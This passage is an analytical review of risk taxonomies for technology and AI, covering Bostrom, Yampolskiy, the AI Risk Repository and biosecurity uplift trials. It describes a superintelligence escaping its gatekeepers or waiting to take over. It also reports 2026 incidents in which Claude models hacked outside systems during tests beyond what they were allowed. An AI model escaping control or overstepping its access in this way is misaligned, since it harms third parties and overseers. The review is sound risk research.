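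Nielsen also describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium. Fire would be unknown there and would seem impossible, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so someone who learned enough chemistry could set the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. The inhabitants could not have inferred this danger from their long record of safety.

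But if a good safety record is no evidence against a black ball, the hypothesis becomes very hard to test, and imagined planets show only that it could be true.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", because it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more government against unlikely ones that would justify less. Bostrom wrote almost nothing about the dangers of stronger governance, partly because he thought they were well known. Hanson answers that anyone who looks for new reasons for stronger governance should also look for new reasons against it.

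This seems to be the best objection to the paper, and the low threshold for devastation makes it stronger. Civilization might recover from the death of 15 per cent of humanity, but a world government that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe. Stabilizing the world could therefore risk a permanent disaster to prevent a recoverable one. Bostrom acknowledges that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative, but he leaves the overall balance undecided.

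### Does the hypothesis call for mass surveillance?

Bostrom concludes that being generally able to survive black balls would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He describes one possible form of this policing, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious.

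Later critics mostly object to this part. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call the paper the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead. They fear that a global elite would pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a more practical criticism in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024). They write that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the powerful states and companies that control surveillance often create the dangers.

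A reader commenting on the forum post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argued that critics often misread Bostrom, and that he claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions. The reader is right that Bostrom never recommends the Panopticon all things considered. But Bostrom's claim is broader than the reader says. He writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that democratize mass destruction would need real-time surveillance everywhere. This applies only to a general capacity, since a good enough vaccine could deal with one particular pathogen without anyone being watched.

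In his paper, Bostrom rules out only a halt to nearly all invention, and he favors discouraging some lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. But Cremer and Kemp also write as though he had ruled out stopping particular technologies. They make a stronger point when they ask why existential risk researchers so rarely consider bans. They cite a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which the United States had tried during the Vietnam War. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research. However, this was a fairly easy case for a ban because the technology was already limited and unreliable, as Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development*.

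### Can anyone look into the urn?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look random, when engineers actually build new technologies out of existing ones in steps that other people can follow. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in computer games, that would show where the dangerous ones are before anyone reaches them. He argues that a good mechanic needs to know how a car's main groups of parts work together, but doesn't need to know every part.

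This differs less from Bostrom's view than it seems to, because he admits that the metaphor is limited. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their color, and that elastic bands might tie some together so that pulling out one drags others along. But he doesn't suggest a systematic search.

Ćirković expects critics to say that the map would be too complex to draw. In response, he lists experts who wrongly called things impossible, and puts the burden of proof on the skeptics. The list also weakens his own case, because it shows how badly experts can misjudge future technology. The map would also be an attention hazard, perhaps the worst imaginable, because an attacker could use it to choose which of many possible weapons to pursue, so its makers would have to keep the most useful parts secret.

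Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by fighting totalitarianism, which he believes radicalizes many of the residual's members. His case rests heavily on the story of Ye Wenjie, a character in a novel by Liu Cixin who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death, so it's still a hypothesis. If Bostrom's estimate is right, even halving the residual would do little about type 1 vulnerabilities, though there are many other reasons to oppose totalitarianism.

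### Technologies that make other technologies safer

A vulnerability can close when somebody invents a defense. This makes it important which technologies arrive first, and Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, sort technologies on that basis. Some increase a given risk. Others reduce it, and these are of three kinds, which climate change illustrates well:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself so that it does less harm. Equipment that captures carbon at a coal plant is an example.
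- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology alone and protect people from its effects, as a sea wall does.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk. Solar power can replace the coal plant.

The classification underlies differential technology development, the strategy of delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Bostrom proposed the principle in 2002. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) used the name in a preprint, *Differential technology development*, but called the approach "risk-sensitive innovation" in the published version. They presented it as one way to generate policy options, not as a replacement for broader regulation.

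Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous technology carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until a defense against it arrives. The total chance is about 18 per cent if the defense comes twenty years after the technology, and about 5 per cent if it comes five years after. Delaying the technology by fifteen years shortens the gap as much as speeding up the defense by fifteen years. Either can reduce the risk even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. But if no adequate defense is possible, the yearly risk continues indefinitely, and delaying the technology only postpones when it starts.

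Sandberg prefers speeding up protection, partly because bans have a mixed record. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. The international ban on blinding laser weapons, for example, came into force in 1998, before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and countries have largely supported it. Bans tend to fail when people have strong reasons to want something and can develop it cheaply and out of sight, as with recreational drugs. They are therefore least suited to type 1 vulnerabilities, in which almost anyone can make a weapon.

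Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which technologies will turn out to be riskier. They also ask why fine-tuning the speed of many connected technologies should be easier than banning the dangerous ones. That question sets up a false choice, since Sandbrink and colleagues explicitly include halting a technology among the options. Their doubt about prediction is harder to answer. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing, a modest claim that is probably correct.

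The labels are hard to apply partly because they describe what a technology does to a particular risk. DNA synthesis helps people make vaccines as well as pathogens. Submarine missiles could kill millions of people, but they made a nuclear first strike less attractive. Missile silos could reassure the side that built them, but enough of them could threaten the other side with a first strike. A funder therefore has to ask which risk a technology affects and under what circumstances.

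Even a correct classification doesn't give anyone a reason to act on it. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little protective technology because safety is often a public good, and the companies that develop it can't charge everyone who benefits. Taxes on dangerous technologies might help, but he considers the problem unsolved.

### What fails, how it spreads and why nobody stops it

Different causes can lead to much the same catastrophe. In another chapter of the anthology, Avin, Wintle and colleagues therefore classify global catastrophes by which critical systems fail, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people don't prevent or contain it. A critical system is anything whose disruption beyond some limit could sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Such systems range from the human body to the food supply.

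An asteroid, for example, might strike because nobody can deflect it. Winds would then spread the dust, which would block sunlight and ruin harvests. A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could block sunlight in the same way. Bostrom puts nuclear war among the dangers of powerful states and leaves out asteroids because he is classifying technologies. Grouping the three together makes it clear that ways of producing food without sunlight would help with all of them.

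The question about spread is especially useful for new technology. A pathogen can copy itself and travel by plane, a computer worm can copy itself across networks, and an idea can spread because people want to share it. Avin and colleagues treat the spread of ideas and designs as a separate route to catastrophe, so information hazards fit naturally into their scheme.

Asking why prevention failed separates cases that otherwise look alike. A pandemic might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, or because a laboratory let a virus escape. These failures need different remedies, even if the same virus is involved. Prevention can also fail because of how institutions work. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

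Avin and colleagues tabulate eight scenarios by critical system and means of spread, but not by failure of prevention, because that would require splitting each scenario into many smaller ones. As a result, the most practical part of the scheme is the least developed. They also caution that a measure that helps against several catastrophes doesn't necessarily deserve priority, which also depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each catastrophe.

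### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas, who contribute a further chapter, think existential risk researchers pay too much attention to spectacular causes of death and too little to the weaknesses that make them deadly. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the affected society, such as badly built houses, and exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city on a fault line. At Castle Bravo, the hazard was an explosion much larger than its designers had planned, and the islanders and fishermen were exposed because they were downwind.

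Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can't produce a number, but it shows that reducing any one of them reduces the risk. Liu, Lauta and Maas make an exception for hazards so extreme that the other two quantities hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that destroys everything nearby. Surprising strangelets would be an example.

They then divide vulnerability and exposure according to how each arises.

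| How it arises | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| From human existence itself | People need a steady supply of food, water and air | Earth is within reach of asteroids |
| From failing to act, or indirectly | Nobody has built a defense against asteroids | Overfishing wears down the natural systems people depend on |
| From careless action, or directly | The world relies on a few uniform staple crops | Enthusiasts send messages to aliens who might be hostile |
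| On purpose | Intelligence agencies keep software flaws secret so that they can use them | States keep nuclear arsenals large enough to risk a nuclear winter |

The last row is perhaps the most revealing because it covers dangers that governments maintain deliberately. A country that is ready to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack accepts some risk of accidental war to make its threat believable, not because of ignorance or a lack of safety technology.

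The categories are not always easy to separate. Liu, Lauta and Maas admit that failing to act is hard to distinguish from acting carelessly. They list uniform crops as a vulnerability but intensive agriculture as an exposure, although the two often go together.

"Vulnerability" also has a different meaning here than in Bostrom's paper. His vulnerabilities combine a dangerous technology with a world too weakly governed to cope with it, so in the formula's terms they include both a hazard and a weakness. The weaknesses he cares about most are in policing and global governance. The broader scheme draws attention to others, such as the lack of immunity to smallpox. If a government stored enough vaccine, a recreated virus could kill far fewer people, even though its genome would still be public and DNA synthesis would be just as cheap.

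## Where does a technology with broad capabilities fit?

A recreated smallpox virus would do harm mainly by infecting people, but some other technologies could do harm in many ways. Economists call a technology general-purpose if people use it across many fields and it speeds up invention within them. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence.

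A general-purpose technology is hard to classify in any scheme that gives each hazard one place. If we sort by technology, a single entry for electricity covers electric shocks, house fires and the power supply of a uranium enrichment plant. If we sort by harm, electricity appears in almost every category, and we learn little about electricity itself. AI adds another difficulty, because a program may do things nobody asked it to do.

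### Robot hazards and artificial intelligence hazards

In his 2011 typology, Bostrom defines a robot hazard as a risk that derives substantially from the physical capabilities of a robotic system. His example is an autonomous vehicle that carries explosive missiles and can launch them on its own initiative. An artificial intelligence hazard is a computer-related risk whose threat comes mainly from the program's cognitive sophistication rather than from the actuators it can use at the start. Actuators are parts, such as motors and robot arms, that a machine uses to act on its surroundings.

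The qualification "at the start" matters because a clever program might gain new actuators. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, that can only exchange text with its human gatekeepers. It might hack its way out or persuade someone to release it. It could then develop new technologies by persuading people to act for it or by taking over robots. Bostrom thinks the danger may depend much more on the system's cognitive abilities and goal structure than on the equipment it starts with. He adds that an AI would have to be very advanced to pose a significant threat through its own ingenuity.

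Both definitions can apply to one machine, since a robot hazard has to come "substantially" from the hardware and an artificial intelligence hazard "primarily" from the software. A drone that finds its own targets could satisfy both if most of the danger came from its software and a substantial part came from its explosives.

It is also unclear whether an artificial intelligence hazard includes what people do with a program. The definition specifies only the source of the threat, so a criminal who runs a fraud with very clever software might count. But everything Bostrom writes about the category concerns the program's own agency, so he probably intended the narrower reading.

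### A table that disagrees with the text

Bostrom's summary table lists the artificial intelligence hazard as a subtype of information system hazard, next to the failure and misuse of computer infrastructure, but the text of the same paper contradicts this. Except in a few special cases, such as a computer virus that infects the operating system of a robot or an AI, Bostrom does not count robot and artificial intelligence hazards as information system hazards. He writes that they enter the typology in the same way as the risks of any other potentially dangerous technological development, which makes them development hazards.

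The mismatch already appears in Bostrom's 2009 draft, where the table is near the end. For the published version, he moved the table close to the beginning and left the AI entry unchanged. The mismatch may be a slip that he missed during two years of revision. Or the table may have been meant only to list the terms that each part of the paper introduces, but then it should also include the robot hazard, which is missing from both versions of the table.

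The text is the better guide because Bostrom explains its position in a footnote. He grants that robots and advanced AI are information systems in some sense, but notes that the human brain is too. He argues that the risks from intelligence in general, or from a robot's physical equipment, are so varied that a single category for them would not be very illuminating.

The table groups the dangers of AI with viruses and corrupted databases, so a reader might expect ordinary computer security to deal with them. Security helps when an outsider tampers with a system, but it is much less useful when the danger comes from goals the system already has.

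Bostrom's reason also counts against the category he prefers, because development hazards are at least as varied, ranging from engineered pathogens to the effects of lower infant mortality. In his defense, calling something a development hazard claims only that progress in knowledge produced it, whereas calling it an information system hazard specifies how the harm arises. AI therefore belongs among the development hazards, but that classification tells us very little. It doesn't even narrow the progress to one field, since Bostrom expects AI researchers to draw on neuroscience, cognitive science, the foundations of probability and semiconductor physics as well as computer science.

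The same AI research may create both development hazards and enemy hazards. A program that escapes its makers' control would be dangerous even if they had no rivals, so that risk is a development hazard. The risk that a hostile army will acquire better targeting software is an enemy hazard, because it would disappear if the army did.

### AI under the four types of vulnerability

Bostrom's later scheme, which sorts the ways a technology could devastate civilization, allows a technology to fall under more than one type. AI can fit all four, though Bostrom puts it only under type 2a, in which powerful actors have incentives to cause or risk mass destruction. The other three placements in the table are inferences from his definitions.

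| Type | A possible pathway for AI | Whose placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A widely available model guides a small group through making a pathogen | Inferred |
| 2a | Developers in a race release a superintelligence before it is safe | Bostrom's |
| 2b | Millions of firms and offices each hand a few more decisions to AI, until people have lost control of the whole | Inferred |
| 0 | Responsible developers release a system with a dangerous goal that their tests missed | Inferred |

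Bostrom describes a race between AI developers in one of his endnotes. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to a competitor who will take greater risks. None of the developers wants a disaster, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone might make things worse.

In the main text he also lists AI, swarms of killer drones, biological weapons and atomically precise manufacturing as technologies that could one day create a situation like the safe first strike. In another note he says that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI and drones were already threatening to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. In that case AI would contribute to the damage only indirectly, by making nuclear weapons more tempting to use.

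A third example concerns rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power. The prospect of revolt and economic collapse usually restrains them, but an AI police force that could suppress any resistance and robots that could replace the workers would weaken both restraints. Bostrom adds that the same inventions would probably also weaken the motive, because such a ruler could hold power without killing anyone and would be rich enough to keep everybody comfortable. This offers some reassurance about rulers who kill for gain, but not about those who kill out of hatred.

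The inferred placements are less secure. AI fits Type 1, in which a few destructive people are enough to cause a catastrophe, only if a model gives amateurs an ability they would otherwise lack. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

Handing work to AI could fit Type 2b, in which many small actions add up to disaster, because it could easily save enough money to tempt half the world. But it might not meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which he measures in deaths and lost GDP. A gradual loss of control might kill nobody while GDP kept growing. If the loss was permanent, it could still be an existential catastrophe, so this pathway fits Bostrom's stricter, existential version of the hypothesis better than the ordinary one.

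Type 0 requires a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people would have accepted by mistake. The general danger of AI is hardly hidden, since researchers have argued about it in public for decades, but a flaw in a particular system could be. If the developers suspected the flaw but released the system because a competitor was close behind, the disaster would be type 2a instead, even though the system was the same.

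A deeper problem with fitting AI into this scheme is that in all four types, people or states do the damage, on purpose or by accident. A system that pursues its own goals is neither a member of the apocalyptic residual nor a government with an incentive to do damage. Bostrom's scheme can treat such a case as an accident, which correctly describes the developers' role. But calling it an accident omits that a capable AI might work around people's attempts to stop it, unlike the strange matter in his physics example, which would spread by fixed laws.

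AI would also do most of the monitoring in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, his imagined defense against type-1 vulnerabilities. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth, at about $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. AI could therefore help close one vulnerability even though it opens another, but the Panopticon would bring its own dangers.

### Are biotechnology and nanotechnology any easier to place?

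Biotechnology also falls under more than one type. Bostrom puts a pathogen that a small team could make under type 1, but he also lists biological weapons under type 2a. A laboratory accident that nobody could have foreseen would presumably be type 0.

The biological pathways have more in common than those of AI. Nearly all of the catastrophic ones require someone to make an organism that then infects people, so defenders can identify points at which to act. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored providers could synthesize DNA as a service, so that nobody else would need a machine. The nearest equivalent for AI is the large computing clusters that developers use to train the most capable models. But once a developer releases a trained model for download, anyone can copy it, and no comparable bottleneck helps against a ruler's robot police or a gradual loss of control.

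Molecular nanotechnology would be closer to AI in breadth if it worked as its proponents hope, because machines that build with molecular precision could make a great many things. Bostrom discusses it mostly as a source of weapons. It is easier to classify than AI largely because it doesn't exist yet, so people have had less chance to find out what else it might do. An advanced AI might also invent it, and the same catastrophe would then be listed under both AI and nanotechnology.

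### When and how does a system become dangerous?

Researchers who study only AI have tried to sort its dangers more finely. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, starts from Bostrom's definition of an artificial intelligence hazard and classifies systems by how they became hazardous. He uses two stages, before and after deployment, and four causes, which makes eight combinations. Most of the examples below are shortened versions of his.

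| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds an autonomous weapon, or a programmer sabotages a safe project | A hacker reverses a system's goal, so that it maximizes cancer cases instead of curing them |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | A user issues a badly thought-out command |
| Environment | Someone runs an unknown program found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
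| Independently | A system that improves itself develops unwanted properties along the way | A self-improving system behaves well for years while it waits for a chance to take over |

The matrix helps researchers check that they haven't overlooked a route to dangerous AI. Yampolskiy mentions sabotage by a janitor with access to the building, which few people who worry about badly designed goals also consider. The matrix also separates cases that need different remedies, since better design would not stop a hacker.

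The cells in Yampolskiy's classification are much less distinct than they look. He acknowledges that most of the problems could go in several cells, and that he put each where it seemed most likely to occur. He considers the line between the two stages very blurry for a self-improving system. The causes are also hard to separate. He lists swearing by IBM's Watson computer under independent causes, but Watson learned it from bad data, and someone could equally call that a mistake by the people who supplied the data.

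Yampolskiy's main argument is that AI deliberately designed to be malevolent is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of unsafe component. This is plausible about the worst case a designer could produce. But whether deliberate design is the largest part of the risk also depends on how many people would want such a system and could build one. If far more developers make mistakes than intend harm, mistakes could easily account for more of the danger.

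The matrix also leaves out harm from systems that work properly. Yampolskiy counts technological unemployment as a mild danger, but it is hard to place in a cell because the machine has not malfunctioned. The race between developers is missing for a similar reason. It explains why people release unsafe systems, while the matrix records only that a system was unsafe.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

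*Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, added structural risks to the two categories people had commonly used, accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend, and misuse happens when someone uses it to do harm. Structural risks arise from the way AI changes people's circumstances and incentives.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the difference with an apparently simple accident in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace that choice to competitive pressure on the company. An analyst who looked only at the last step before the crash would recommend better software and miss why the engineers had disabled the braking.

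The risk to nuclear deterrence that worries Bostrom would also be a structural risk, since a government might strike first even if the software worked properly and nobody used it in a way its designers had ruled out.

The car example suggests that structure works better as a second question about each case than as a third category. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, so a single label would omit either what happened or why.

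The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, uses a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classifies loss of control over AI as a malfunction, and effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks. "Malfunction" is an awkward word for loss of control, because a system that skillfully pursues the goal its training gave it is in one sense working very well, and the fault lies in the training.

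The International AI Safety Report's systemic risks also cover less than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risks, because the report's category is mainly a group of broad social harms. If a race between developers led to a loss of control, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would class the race as a structural risk, but the report would class the resulting harm as a malfunction.

### What a catalog of 1,725 risks can show

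By the mid-2020s there were so many lists of AI risks that researchers began to classify the lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built from 74 documents, each proposing its own classification. One reason for the database was that people used the same word for different things. "Privacy" might refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

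They found 43 of the documents through a literature search in April 2024 and added 31 more on experts' recommendations by December 2025. They extracted 1,725 entries from the documents and sorted the entries in two ways, similar to Bostrom's two lists.

One is by cause. Each entry gets a code for who or what causes the risk (a human, an AI system, or something else, including an interaction of the two), another for whether the outcome was intended, and a third for whether it happens before or after deployment. Slattery and colleagues could code 86 per cent of the entries this way. The other is by the kind of hazard or harm, in seven domains with 24 subdomains:

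- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These domains contain 87 per cent of the repository's entries and overlap by design, so one risk can belong to several. The subdomain for dangerous capabilities, for instance, covers mass harm whether it comes from malicious people, a system with the wrong goals or a simple failure. At least in that subdomain, the repository accommodates a broad technology by not assigning each hazard a single place.

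Slattery and colleagues counted both categories and subcategories to reach 1,725, so the figure isn't the number of different risks that AI poses. A document that lists "privacy risks" and, under that heading, the leaking of sensitive information contributes two entries, and other documents contribute similar ones.

The repository is a good measure of how much attention different risks receive. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covers 20. More than three quarters of the documents deal with system safety, but only 7 per cent discuss risks from interactions between AI systems and only 3 per cent discuss the welfare of AI systems. About 62 per cent of the coded risks occur after deployment and 13 per cent before it.

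These percentages don't measure how likely or serious a risk is. Slattery and colleagues say they didn't record either, or how risks interact. A very serious danger would look small in the database if most authors had neglected it. Slattery and colleagues also haven't tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same categories, which matters for a tool meant to give people a common language.

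Four of the subdomains correspond quite well to the pathways listed above under Bostrom's types. Weapons and mass harm could lead to a type 1 vulnerability, competition between developers to type 2a, loss of human agency to type 2b, and systems with goals that conflict with their designers' to type 0. The match is useful because researchers can use the repository to find pathways that Bostrom didn't consider, and his types add a threshold of severity that the repository lacks. The repository doesn't rank a risk of mass death above a risk of biased hiring software.

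### A test case: the Claude incidents of 2026

A real case tests these schemes better than an imaginary one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude, the company's family of AI models, gained unauthorized access to outsiders' computer systems. All four happened during tests of the models' hacking ability that the same partner company had built. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the real internet. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products.

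Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records and disclosed them in July. Some records missed by that search turned up in August. They contained a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found the same four incidents but nothing else as serious.

Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. The January case was the mildest. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally made its task impossible, failed eight times to quit, and then looked for another way to finish. It considered that the target might belong to an uninvolved third party in only 1 per cent of its recorded reasoning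 steps. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it answered 79 per cent of the time that the system had been built for the exercise, and otherwise that the system was a real machine but still part of the exercise. These answers are weak evidence of why the model acted as it did, since a model asked later may just produce a plausible explanation, but they agree with the reasoning recorded at the time.

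The schemes place these events as follows.

| Scheme | Closest fit | What makes it awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's typology | Artificial intelligence hazard, and so a development hazard | The faulty network setup was also an information system hazard |
| Bostrom's four types | None, since the damage was nowhere near devastation | It looks like a very small type 0 accident |
| Yampolskiy's matrix | By mistake, before deployment | Testers had left out the safeguards on purpose |
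| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | There may have been structural causes that no one has described |
| AI Risk Repository | An AI system acting against its designers' goals | Dangerous capabilities, poor robustness and security weaknesses fit too |

Bostrom's disputed table classifies these incidents fairly well. They involve an artificial intelligence hazard, because the models used their own skill to get into other people's computers. They also involve what he calls an information system hazard, because the models could reach those computers only through a misconfigured network. The incidents may therefore belong among the special cases for which his text makes an exception. However, he defines information hazards as coming only from true information, so his framework doesn't cover the false assurance that there was no internet access, which was part of the trouble.

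Yampolskiy's matrix gives a reasonable answer if we remember that his stages refer to when a system acquires its dangerous properties, not when it does harm. Anthropic's training had produced the recklessness before the tests began. But the label "before deployment" could mislead readers into thinking nobody outside the company was at risk.

The repository's question about intent is the hardest to answer. It defines an outcome as intentional if it was the expected result of pursuing a goal. By that definition, breaking into the target was intentional but harming an uninvolved organization was not, at least in the January case, where the model treated the target as part of the exercise. The code for the same action therefore depends on which of its results the coder considers.

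A more useful approach is to ask why nobody prevented the harm, as Avin and colleagues suggest for global catastrophes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents that involved several failures, and each failure has its own remedy. The paper names a lapse in operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Another failure was that the company's first search for such incidents missed one.

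In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Checking the network setup would have prevented the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment but not this one, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Preventing this incident would have required closer supervision during the test or a model less willing to do harm to complete its task.

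## Do the categories still work when an AI model can supply or discover the knowledge?

Bostrom's typology is built around a person who has a piece of information and may spread it, as Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction and Blaze had a method for making master keys. An AI model that answers questions fits this description less well. Sometimes it repeats a passage from its training data, and so passes on information that someone had already written down. But it can also assemble an answer from facts scattered across many harmless texts, or discover something nobody knew. In the last case, nobody had the information to withhold before the model produced it.

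Bostrom's definition of an information hazard can cover knowledge that an AI model supplies or discovers, since the definition doesn't depend on who or what spreads the information. But it is harder to apply to a model than to a paper, which an editor can read before publication, because nobody can read every answer a model might give. Some of those answers will be false, and the definition covers only true information. A chatbot that gives a would-be attacker a false answer therefore creates no information hazard, and may even protect the public.

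### When "information hazard" means a privacy leak

Many AI researchers use the term "information hazard" more narrowly. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, listed the risks of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text) in two influential papers, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) and *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022). In both, information hazards are mainly cases where a model leaks private data from its training text or correctly infers something private about a person. Both papers put help with crimes and weapons in a separate category, malicious uses.

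Weidinger's team kept Bostrom's requirement that the information be true, but left out most of the hazards he called "information hazards". MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds tests for AI, doesn't use the term. The first full version of its safety benchmark, AILuminate, came out in December 2024 with twelve hazard categories, including privacy, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and specialized advice. These categories describe the subject of a harmful answer, so a tester can mark answers quickly.

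| What the model does | Bostrom | Weidinger and colleagues | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals a private person's medical history | Data hazard by form, often embarrassment by effect | Information hazard | Privacy |
| Gives working instructions for a biological weapon | Data hazard by form, enemy or development hazard by effect | Malicious use | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Gives dangerous and false medical advice | Outside the definition | Misinformation | Specialized advice |

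The narrower usage can mislead in two ways. A company could truthfully report that it had tested a model for "information hazards" when it had tested only for privacy leaks. AILuminate also sorts by subject, so it puts a vague idea for a weapon in the same category as a detailed recipe, although the recipe would help a beginner far more.

Biosecurity researchers have kept the older meaning. In 2019 they worried about people reading dangerous information, and now they also worry about AI models learning from it. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution titled an episode about dangerous training data "Bioinfohazards", which was also the title of Crawford and colleagues' guide.

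### Wider access and a higher ceiling

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished language models from "biological design tools", programs trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological agents. Language models could give more people access to existing knowledge. Design tools could raise the ceiling of harm, the worst that anyone could do, because experts could use them to make agents that do not exist in nature. In the easy nukes calculation, language models would increase the number of people able to attack, and design tools would increase the number of deaths per attack.

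Sandbrink illustrates the first danger with Aum Shinrikyo. One hypothesis is that the cult's biological program failed because its lead scientist, though a trained virologist, didn't appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. In 2023 a chatbot could readily explain this. The difference was never a secret, but a search engine is most useful to people who know what to ask, whereas a language model can raise points the user hadn't thought of. This resembles an attention hazard, except that the model draws the user's attention to an idea in a private conversation, where nobody else can see what the user has learned.

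Sandbrink acknowledged that the cult also failed for other reasons. He was unsure how much models could help with tacit knowledge, which people can't easily write down. He expected them to help little with muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette. He thought they could help more with tricks that scientists could put into words but usually don't, and with problems that call for expertise from several fields.

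He worried about design tools for different reasons. Biologists have hypothesized that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and causing severe disease, and someone using these tools might get around it. Better design could also make biological weapons more attractive to governments. The United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops.

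The distinction is useful but probably temporary. Someone with a designed genome still has to make the organism, and a language model could help with that work. Sandbrink also expected that language models with extra training on biological data might become the most powerful design tools. A single program would then both widen access and increase the maximum possible harm.

He called most of these risks speculative in 2023, but design tools have since advanced quickly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. According to NPR's *Researchers have successfully used AI to create brand new viruses* (2026), scientists have used AI to generate novel viruses in a laboratory for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports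 that 16 of the designs worked, infecting and killing the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses of this kind attack bacteria, not people, so the experiment didn't raise the ceiling of harm. But it showed that a model can supply working biological information that no person or library had.

### Do language models help beginners in a laboratory?

Two trials published in February 2026 had very different results on how much AI models widen access to knowledge. In the first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used several leading models and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison, novices with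 models did better than the experts.

That comparison is imperfect, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have. Safeguards made little difference, since about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

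The other trial took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

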